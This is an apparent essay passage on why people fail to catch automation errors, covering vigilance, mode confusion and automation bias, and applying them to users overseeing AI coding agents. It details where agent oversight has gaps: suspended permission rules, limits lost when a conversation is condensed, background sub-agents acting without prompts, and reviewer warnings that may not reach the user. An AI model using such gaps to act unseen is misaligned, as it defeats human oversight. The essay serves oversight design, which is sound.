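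The evidence for lower sensitivity has since weakened. Klein and Feltmate report that when other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then tested 356 people at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, with signals hidden in moving visual noise. They chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. People did become more reluctant to report signals and lapsed more often. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task.

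Klein and Feltmate still think a loss of sensitivity can't be ruled out for every kind of watch, and Robison and colleagues reported one this August. In their data, though, hits fell while false alarms barely changed, which can also happen when false alarms are already few and observers start to require more evidence before reporting a signal. On balance, observers mostly get worse because they require more evidence and because their minds wander more often. Both are easier to reverse than failing eyesight, which is consistent with how quickly a telephone call or a score restored performance.

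### Rarer signals, more misses

Observers probably come to need more evidence before they report a signal because they learn how rare signals are. Teichner noted that experimenters usually let people practise with many more signals than the real watch contains. People therefore begin the watch expecting too many. According to Klein and Feltmate's summary, Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people at first report more signals than there are, then cut back until the two numbers roughly match, a pattern called probability matching.

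Matching has severe consequences when signals are very rare. If p is the share of events that are signals, an observer who matches sets her criterion so that

p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate = p

Solving this for an observer whose sensitivity is always 2 gives:

| How often an event is a signal | Share of signals she catches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
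| 1 in 1,000 | 13% |

Her eyesight and effort are the same in every row.

Experiments have found an effect in the same direction. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people reported them more often, both correctly and mistakenly. Their ability to tell rows with a larger disc from rows without one did not change with time on the task.

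*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment in which people monitored a display in 110-second blocks. Each block contained 16 targets in one condition and two in the other. In the first block, people missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. With practice, misses of frequent targets fell to about 17%, while misses of rare targets rose throughout and reached 76% in the final block. Each figure for rare targets is imprecise because there were only two per block, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards. Performance improved when targets were frequent, so time on the task did not by itself make people worse.

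Baggage screeners work under similar conditions, searching a long series of harmless bags for a weapon. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) includes missed threats at security screenings among the errors that researchers have linked to failures of attention.

Expectations also persist after conditions change. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals did better on a later test than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. The owner's two hundred harmless approvals amounted to long training with no signals, and they probably raised the amount of evidence she would need before thinking an odd account number was worth a phone call.

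### From the clock to the agent

Performance declines less consistently in tasks that resemble real supervision more than watching a pointer does. Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the participants' performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout. Jerison, however, found that people watching three displays got worse from the first signal.

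Results from simulated control tasks are similarly mixed. In *Cue utilization differentiates resource allocation during sustained attention simulated rail control tasks*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues had people run a rail network for 30 minutes, rerouting trains either regularly or only now and then. The mental effort people put in depended partly on how well they used cues in the trains' movements. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes*, people checked sets of three-digit readings, which is closer to checking an agent's payments than watching a clock is. Their attention lapsed more often as time went on, but they also processed the numbers more precisely, and the net effect on their answers was modest. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) asked 123 people to steer in a driving simulator while responding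 to targets for about 12 minutes. Whether and when performance declined depended on the measure and on how fast the targets came.

The half-hour decline probably matters little for a user who glances at her agent now and then, because she never watches long enough for it to develop and breaks restore her attention. Broadbent also concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view, and an approval prompt stays in view until she answers it. The decline should matter more for a programmer who follows the scrolling output of a long session, where a dangerous command may appear for a few seconds among hundreds of harmless ones.

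A user who only glances at an agent misses failures mainly because she is usually not looking. Suppose she checks a running agent for 10 seconds every ten minutes, and a harmful step stays on the screen, and can still be stopped, for 20 seconds. The chance that one of her glances overlaps with it is (10 + 20)/600, or 5%, so she would miss 95% of such steps. That loss is much larger than the 10% decline in detection over half an hour among Mackworth's observers, who were supposed to watch continuously.

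A user overseeing an AI agent also has more reason to let her mind wander than people in a laboratory, who have little else to do. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced mind wandering, the urge to look at other media, and the decline in performance. A user who stands to lose her own money may well be more motivated than a student earning course credit. But the wartime radar operators had far more at stake and still missed submarines.

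The effect of rarity carries over best, because it depends on what a person has come to expect and not on how long she has been watching. It may even be stronger for people overseeing agents than in any experiment. If Mackworth had made one movement in ten thousand a double jump, he would have waited almost three hours for each one, so laboratories can hardly test signals that rare. Guards do face them, and according to See, sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant.

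An agent's user is also likely to have a lower sensitivity than Mackworth's observers, who knew exactly what a double jump looked like, because nobody can list an agent's harmful actions in advance. If one event in a hundred is a signal and an observer reports signals at that same rate, she would catch 32% of them with a sensitivity of 2 but only 9% with a sensitivity of 1.

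## Mode confusion: not knowing what the system is doing

A person can watch an automated system closely, notice a problem, step in promptly and still make things worse because she is wrong about what the system is doing. Researchers call this mode confusion, the belief that a system is in one operating state when it is in another. It affects understanding, the third of the five steps in an override, and paying closer attention doesn't necessarily prevent it.

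Ordinary cruise control can cause mode confusion. Suppose a driver sets it to 60 miles an hour, then presses the accelerator to pass some lorries and stays at 75 for ten minutes. The cruise control is still on, but her foot is overriding it, and the only sign is a small icon that she stopped noticing long ago. On the exit ramp she lifts her foot. The car slows as she expects until it reaches 60, then holds that speed into the bend, because lifting her foot has a different effect when cruise control is on. Although she was watching the road the whole time, she acted on an outdated idea of what the car was doing, since the system took over again without a new command from her and the display barely showed it.

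### What pilots knew about their automation

Airline pilots met the same problem on a larger scale in the 1980s, when flight management systems took over much of the flying. Pilots type in a route with altitudes and speeds, and the computer follows it. They can also dial in one value at a time, such as a new altitude, and choose a mode for reaching it. Each mode has its own rules, including whether the engines or the angle of the nose controls the speed. Some modes start when a pilot presses a button, but others start when the aircraft reaches a target or when the system steps in to keep it within safe limits. Short labels on the main display show which modes are active.

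*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) began with a survey of 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they didn't understand. Experience helped, since 67% of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed with the second statement. Pilots who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high.

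In one report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why, and it then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded.

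Sarter and Woods next had 20 pilots, one at a time, fly an hour-long route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of automation, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

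Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. They left out disconnecting the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, which would push the throttles forward again below 64 knots. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back, but a pilot who doesn't expect them to move has no reason to hold them. The other four gave the right answer, though one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was merely standard procedure.

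Later the experimenters asked the pilots how to get out of the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered a turn to avoid other traffic. Seven pilots didn't know any way to do this. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button again. These pilots had the formal power to override the automation and a good reason to use it, but in a real emergency many would have lost time pressing a button that did nothing.

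The experimenters also cut off the radio signal that guides the final descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument that showed the loss. The only sign was that some markers had disappeared. Sarter and Woods concluded that the absence of something is a poor way to indicate a fault.

The study was small, and pilots described many of their actions instead of performing them, but a later experiment supports it. In that experiment, outlined in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator for an hour while researchers tracked their eyes and occasionally made the mode display show something false. The pilots watched speed, height and other basic readings far more than the mode labels, and they often missed changes of mode. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it implied for the aircraft.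 Mumaw and Billman conclude more generally, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, that looking at an indication may not produce awareness or understanding of it.

Automation that acts by itself also makes mode confusion more dangerous. Sarter and Woods note that a word processor's user has to do something before a mistake about the mode can matter. A flight management system can carry out a long sequence of actions unaided, so a pilot who is wrong about its mode can cause harm by doing nothing.

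### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash partly to one change of mode.

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying it tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called flight level change. But the autopilot was set to a higher altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot switched the autopilot off and pulled the throttles back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that pulling them back had put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed.

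At 500 feet the aircraft had just slowed to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, which may have looked reassuring. But the engines were still idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 it needed, which left 25 seconds before it reached the ground. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added power, but the aircraft could no longer climb away. Moore, writing for a US pilots' association, reported the investigators' view that acting nine seconds sooner could have been enough.

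The pilot responded quickly to an unwanted climb by switching off the autopilot and cutting the power. This also removed the automatic speed control he was relying on, and he later said he was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far. A large, easily reached override control would not have helped him, because he had already used the controls he had.

Another control could have saved the flight, and the crew nearly used it. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both switches had been off at once, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed and held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning one back on, but this crew followed it loosely, and the two switches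 were never off together.

Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The instruments showed the speed throughout, and the NTSB blamed the crew's poor monitoring of it, along with fatigue, weak training and a late decision to abandon the landing. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Boeing denied the 777's automation had contributed and pointed to the aircraft's safety record. A good record shows that crews rarely made this mistake with fatal results, but they may still not have understood how the modes worked, since most landings would never have tested that. The NTSB listed the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing causes because they made a mode error more likely.

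The most useful finding for displays is that the aircraft's low-speed warning was designed for cruising flight, where there is plenty of height to recover. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to have specialists develop requirements for an alert that depends on the phase of flight. It also asked for a review of the 777's automation to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. An alert that took account of speed, height and the time engines need to respond would work even if the crew were wrong about the mode, because it would warn them about the danger itself.

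### Drivers

Unlike pilots, who get months of training on a new aircraft, most drivers get none on a new car. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class that could keep its speed, distance and lane. Half of them first got a short explanation of the system's icons. Most could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. But many didn't understand what was happening when the car hadn't yet detected the vehicle in front, and most of those without the explanation couldn't work out why lane centering was sometimes inactive.

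The participants watched videos, so they couldn't feel the steering wheel as real drivers can. But they had been asked to study the display, which few drivers do for long. Their mistakes were also of a dangerous kind, because a driver who believes the car has detected an obstacle has less reason to brake.

A system's name can mislead people before they see any display. In a companion survey, the institute asked about the names of several driver-assistance systems, all of which require the driver's constant attention. About 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems.

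### Two valves and too many alarms

A display can also mislead operators by showing a command as if it had been carried out. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure. It should have closed within seconds but stuck open. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that a light on the control panel went out when the electric power holding the valve open was cut. The operators thought this meant the valve had shut, but it showed only that the power was off. Reactor coolant escaped for over two hours. Another reading misled the operators into thinking the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

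The operators naturally concluded from the light that the valve was closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which was a clue that they were wrong, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a hot pipe no longer struck them as unusual. Designers should measure what the operator cares about, which here was the valve's position, and label anything else as a command.

Fifteen years later, the opposite mistake helped cause an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant on the morning of 24 July 1994, and the operators were trying to keep one unit running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and could not get out.

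The summary also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process. An operator who could compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have noticed that the valve reading was impossible. Instead, the operators had to piece the situation together from separate screens while alarms went off. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a five-hour barrage of alarms. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on an alarm in that time, or judge which alarms matter most.

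Under HSE's principles for alarms, every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and come early enough for the operator to carry out that response. By this standard, adding an alarm for one more fault can make a plant less safe if it makes the other alarms easier to miss. Approval prompts from an AI agent often don't meet this standard either, because the answer is nearly always "allow".

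### One key, several permission modes

AI agents have modes too. Claude Code has six permission modes, which determine what it may do without asking. In Manual mode it asks before most edits and commands. In "accept edits" mode it edits project files without asking, and in plan mode it investigates and proposes changes without editing the program. In auto mode the automated reviewer takes the user's place. In "don't ask" mode it refuses to do anything it would otherwise have to ask about, and in "bypass permissions" mode it skips almost all checks.

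According to Anthropic's documentation, pressing Shift and Tab in a terminal switches the session from auto to Manual, then to "accept edits", to plan mode and back to auto. If the programmer has made "bypass permissions" available, it comes between plan mode and auto. But when a finished plan is awaiting her approval, the same keys approve it, and the agent starts work. To leave plan mode without approving the plan, she has to press Escape first. Having the same action mean different things in different states is a classic cause of mode errors.

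The mode can also change as a side effect of another decision. When the agent asks to run a shell command, the user may be offered the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Approving a plan switches the mode too, and the modes offered depend on how the session started. Auto mode can also pause without any decision from the user. This happens when the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, and the ordinary prompts then return. Approving the next action resumes auto mode, although the user may think she has allowed only that action.

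The status bar shows the current mode in a short label. The labels for auto, "accept edits", "don't ask" and "bypass permissions" all begin with the same pair of arrows, so a programmer has to read the words to tell a mode that refuses unapproved actions from one that allows nearly everything. The label is accurate, as the mode labels in the 747 simulator normally were, but many programmers probably read it about as often as the pilots in that simulator read theirs.

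### When the careful choice removes a check

Standing permissions make the mode label even less informative, because they change what a mode does. Suppose that in March a programmer gets tired of prompts and writes a rule allowing any command that runs Python. In the autumn, her sessions begin opening in auto mode. Anthropic suspends such broad rules in auto mode, because they would let commands skip the reviewer, but leaves them in her settings file. For weeks the reviewer checks her agent's Python commands, and she forgets the rule.

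One Friday, before letting the agent work near irreplaceable data, she switches to Manual mode to be careful. The status bar shows the change, and she expects a prompt before every command. But leaving auto mode has restored her old rule. The agent writes a Python script to tidy the folder and runs it without prompting her or having a reviewer check the command, and the script deletes last year's results.

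| What the agent wants to run | In auto mode | In Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| A Python script, under her rule allowing all Python | The reviewer checks it | It runs unchecked |
| The project's tests, under a narrow rule allowing only that command | It runs unchecked | It runs unchecked |
| An upload to an outside server, with no rule | The reviewer checks it | She is asked |

The automated reviewer might have missed the deletion, but its default instructions are to block actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Switching to Manual gave her more control over the upload but removed the only check on the Python script. Like the Asiana pilot, she took control back from the automation and lost a protection she didn't know depended on the mode.

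She could have found the rule with Anthropic's /permissions command, which lists every standing permission and the file it comes from. A rule that denies a command or requires approval for it also takes precedence over one that allows it. But a person opens that list only if she already suspects that she has misunderstood the state of the session. A notice shown when she switched modes would reach her when she needed it, for example "Manual mode on: 1 saved rule still lets any Python command run without asking".

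Auto mode can also miss a rule it should set aside. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete", so a programmer with an unusual broad rule may believe that the reviewer sees every risky command when some never reach it.

This example follows from documented behaviour, but it doesn't show that programmers actually make this mistake. Anthropic's figures on standing permissions show that many users have rules like the programmer's, but not how many have forgotten them or would expect Manual mode to cancel them. The claim that programmers lose track of permission modes rests on an analogy with pilots. The analogy is fairly strong, because pilots lose track of modes despite training far longer on their automation than most programmers do on an agent, and the agent's modes also change in indirect ways. But a programmer has fewer modes to track than a pilot, and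 she can safely stop to check them.

Sarter and Woods's method would test the claim with little effort. Researchers could interrupt real sessions, name a command, ask the user what would happen if the agent tried to run it now, and check the answer against the agent's actual settings. This would be more useful than asking people to name the current mode, because the programmer in the example could name the mode correctly and still be wrong about what would happen.

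### Rules and reports that have gone out of date

Programmers can also give an agent limits in conversation, such as "don't push" to keep it from uploading code. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer blocks actions that would break such a limit. But it rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when a long conversation is condensed to save space. The user then remembers giving an order that no longer has any effect. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

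Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, add more states to keep track of. A programmer can set a permission mode in a sub-agent's own configuration, but in auto mode Claude Code ignores it and applies the main session's rules. Also in auto mode, the agent asks for permission the first time it tries to read a file outside the project with one of its file tools, but if the session is running in the background, it goes ahead without asking. A programmer who has learned how the agent behaves while she watches may therefore be wrong about what it does in the background.

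She usually learns about background work from a summary. If a sub-agent did the work and reported to the main agent, she reads the main agent's summary of that report. In auto mode, the reviewer also examines a sub-agent's work when it finishes. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the report sent to the main agent, and she sees the warning only if the main agent includes it in what it writes to her.

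One test of such summaries, suggested by the light at Three Mile Island, is whether they describe a command or a result. "Backup completed" may mean only that the agent started the backup program and saw no error. A better report would give the size and date of the backup file, read from the disk after the program had finished. Likewise, the owner of the small firm would learn more from seeing the old and new account numbers side by side, with the source of the change, than from "supplier's details updated". But these reports are longer, and forty a day would recreate the problem at Milford Haven, so they make most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

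## Why people go along with a machine that is usually right

Suppose the agent had shown the owner of the small firm both the old and new account numbers, above a line reading "New bank details checked, safe to pay". She could still have lost the €8,400. She might not have read the numbers, because the agent had been right two hundred times. That would be complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. Or she might have read them, seen that they differed, and accepted the agent's conclusion anyway. That would be automation bias, which means giving a machine's answer too much weight against other evidence. Getting her to read the numbers would fix the complacency but might not fix the bias.

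Researchers also sort the resulting errors by what the machine did. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, defines an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid failed to point it out. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An owner who pays into the new account makes an omission error if the agent gave no warning, and a commission error if it told her the payment was safe. Complacency can lead to either, since a person who doesn't look depends on the machine whether or not it gives advice.

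### One automated task and two manual ones

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation. In the main version, they simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in the aircraft's tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored the gauges. The computer corrected most gauge faults, and the participants had to catch the rest.

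*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method for a group of 24 participants. Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer always caught 14 of them for some participants and always nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

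The groups began at about the same level. After the fourth block, participants with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while those with constant reliability stayed at a low level. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

Whether the computer caught 14 faults in every block or only nine made no significant difference, although catching nine left people with seven failures per block to find instead of two. Vigilance research suggests that the more frequent failures should have been easier to catch. The subgroups were small enough to hide a real difference, but the result fits the researchers' hypothesis that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine's behaviour never changes. On that hypothesis, an AI agent that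 fails at a low, steady rate gives users no reason to revise their opinion of it.

The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. In this experiment, people became complacent only when they had something else to do, as an agent's user nearly always does.

The participants had also received mixed instructions. The experimenters told them to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, then said the computer was not completely reliable and they had to supervise it. Companies that sell agents give their customers much the same message.

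### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka's first experiment shows how much an aid can change what people notice. Eighty students flew a similar simulation with 100 events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

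| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events on which it was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without one missed 3% of those events. Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

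The students made these errors even though, on average, they underrated the aid. They believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Telling users how often an agent fails may therefore do little, because these students already believed that their aid failed more often than it did.

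The aid still improved the overall score. It added about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it was wrong, a net gain of five. That calculation treats all events as equally important. If each event on which the aid failed had mattered more than 1.8 times as much as the others, the students would have been better off without it. The cases an agent gets wrong can easily matter that much more than the ones it gets right. For example, a forged invoice is harder for an agent to handle correctly than a real one, and a mistake on a forged one costs the full amount.

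In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs rather than alone made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions. Students told that they *must* check the aid did no better on either count than students told only that they could. Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

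The finding about pairs is weaker than it looks, because Skitka also gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems. The experiment shows that a second busy person adds little, but it didn't test a second person with time to look. However, Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a related NASA study of two-person crews of professional pilots. The finding about the "Verify" label is a bad sign for the standing notice in many AI products that the output may contain mistakes. That notice is a similarly general reminder to check, and users see it even more often.

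### Trust in a simulated plant

A machine's record may affect how closely people check it by changing how much they trust it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on trust in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Lee introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill.

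A fault affected trust when it occurred and over several later trials. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards or against automation accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Operators also looked more often at controllers they didn't trust. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, likewise found that operators watched automation less the more they trusted it.

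Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on how the plant performed. If the same is true of AI agents, small visible mistakes, such as misspelling a supplier's name, are useful because they remind users that the agent can be wrong about other things too. As developers remove such mistakes, users lose those reminders, while rarer and more serious failures may remain.

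Whether people go along with a machine depends partly on how confident they are in their own judgment. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which people tended to disregard automated advice when they trusted themselves more than the machine, particularly in familiar settings. A programmer may therefore overrule an agent on the code she knows best but go along with it on an unfamiliar database, where she is least able to notice a mistake.

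### What meeting failures in training changes

If failures lower trust, and people watch more closely when they trust less, showing them some failures during training should make them more careful. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the log of clicks showed what every student had looked at.

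All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them also experienced two failures in training, when the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. While the aid gave no alarm, the students who had experienced failures looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

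Three faults later, the aid missed another one. This time 22% of the students who had trained without failures overlooked it, almost as few as in the other group. Experiencing one failure had made them more vigilant than the warning had.

The training did not protect the students against wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern. People who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

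Operators evidently learn to distrust the particular function that has failed them. Muir and Moray, however, found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, though not to separate components. The results may differ because Muir and Moray measured how much trust people reported, while Bahner's team counted what people looked at, and someone can trust a machine less without checking it differently. The narrower result from Bahner's team is more worrying for AI agents. Trainers could cover both functions of the spacecraft aid by including both kinds of failure, but an agent's possible failures are too varied for that.

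The benefit may also wear off. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent outcomes had a large effect. One of the learning rules that the researchers compared works like this:

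new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much each new case counts. If a user with an α of 0.1 thinks her agent is 95% reliable, one failure lowers her estimate to 85.5%, and 20 correct results then raise it to 98%. If the agent fails once in a thousand actions, a user who learns this way is wary for a few dozen actions after each failure and relaxes long before the next one. In the spacecraft experiment, the missed alarms were only two faults apart, so the students' improvement on the second doesn't show how long the lesson lasts.

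### Attention, and whether people should have looked

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and argues that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. As *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises their account, a person with both manual and automated tasks shifts her attention towards the manual ones. This can be rational if the machine is reliable, but it means she discovers the machine's errors late or not at all.

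The account explains why complacency vanished when the gauges were the only task. It also explains the review's findings that both experts and novices are susceptible and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, since skilled people have limited attention too. Merritt and colleagues add evidence from eye tracking that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. However, two attempts to solve the problem by moving that task to the centre of the screen failed, so where people look can't fully explain complacency.

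Inattention accounts for most of the commission errors in the spacecraft experiment. Of the students who ordered the wrong repair, 80% had not looked up everything they needed to test the diagnosis. The other 20% had called up every reading that proved the aid wrong and followed it anyway. Perhaps they looked at the numbers without taking them in, which would still be a failure of attention, or perhaps they understood the numbers but trusted the aid over their own judgment. The click log can't show which happened, but a clearer display would help only in the first case.

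The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but training can still reduce it enough to be worthwhile. Skitka's students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions after learning about the two kinds of error.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to the word "complacency" itself. Calling someone complacent implies that she should have looked more often, and a missed failure doesn't prove that. Even a perfect supervisor with several tasks has to look away from each of them some of the time, and she will miss whatever happens there in the meantime. Merritt and colleagues similarly call it somewhat circular to infer complacency from the errors it supposedly causes. The proper test is whether the person checked the automated task less often than was optimal.

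The gauge experiment shows how much depends on this. A fault that the computer missed lasted ten seconds. Suppose that one glance covers all four gauges and that a participant glances every T seconds, where T is at least 10. She then catches a share 10/T of the faults, so a glance every 20 seconds catches half. Let g be what one glance costs her in steering and fuel management, L the cost of missing a fault, and λ the number of missed faults per second that the computer leaves to her. Her total cost per second is

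g/T + λL(1 − 10/T) = λL + (g − 10λL)/T

Her best policy is to glance every ten seconds if g is less than 10λL, and never to look if g is more. When the computer left her two faults in ten minutes, looking was worthwhile only if missing a fault was more than 30 times as bad as a glance. When it left her seven, the threshold was about nine times. The participants were not given values for g or L, and they were told to concentrate on the other tasks, so someone who ignored the gauges may have chosen correctly.

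Bagheri and Jamieson built a fuller model of this kind in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* and applied it to earlier data. They found that the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with the view that complacency caused the poor monitoring. Their result counts against the idea that people gradually come to neglect a reliable machine. The participants may still have looked too seldom, since people who are improving can be well short of the best strategy.

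A better reply to the objection is that if neglecting the automated task was a sensible trade, people should have done better at something else. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, yet they steered no better and found the work just as hard. A small gain could have gone unnoticed in a group of 80, but missing so many more events for no measurable benefit is hard to call an efficient use of attention.

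Bahner's team came closest to the test that Moray and Inagaki asked for, because they compared what people looked at with what they needed to look at. On average, students sampled 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had been sampling 89%, and those who followed it 49%. This standard identifies the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether verifying it was worth the time and effort, given what was at stake. The evidence that people check too little to catch errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would be better off checking more.

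### Ignoring good advice

People also rely on machines too little. *Measuring the efficiency of automation-aided performance* reports three experiments in which participants did a realistic visual search with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the least efficient model the researchers considered, in which a person defers to the aid half the time, at random.

To see what this costs, assume that a person working alone is right 75% of the time, and equally often whether the aid is right or wrong. In 1,000 cases she would get these numbers right:

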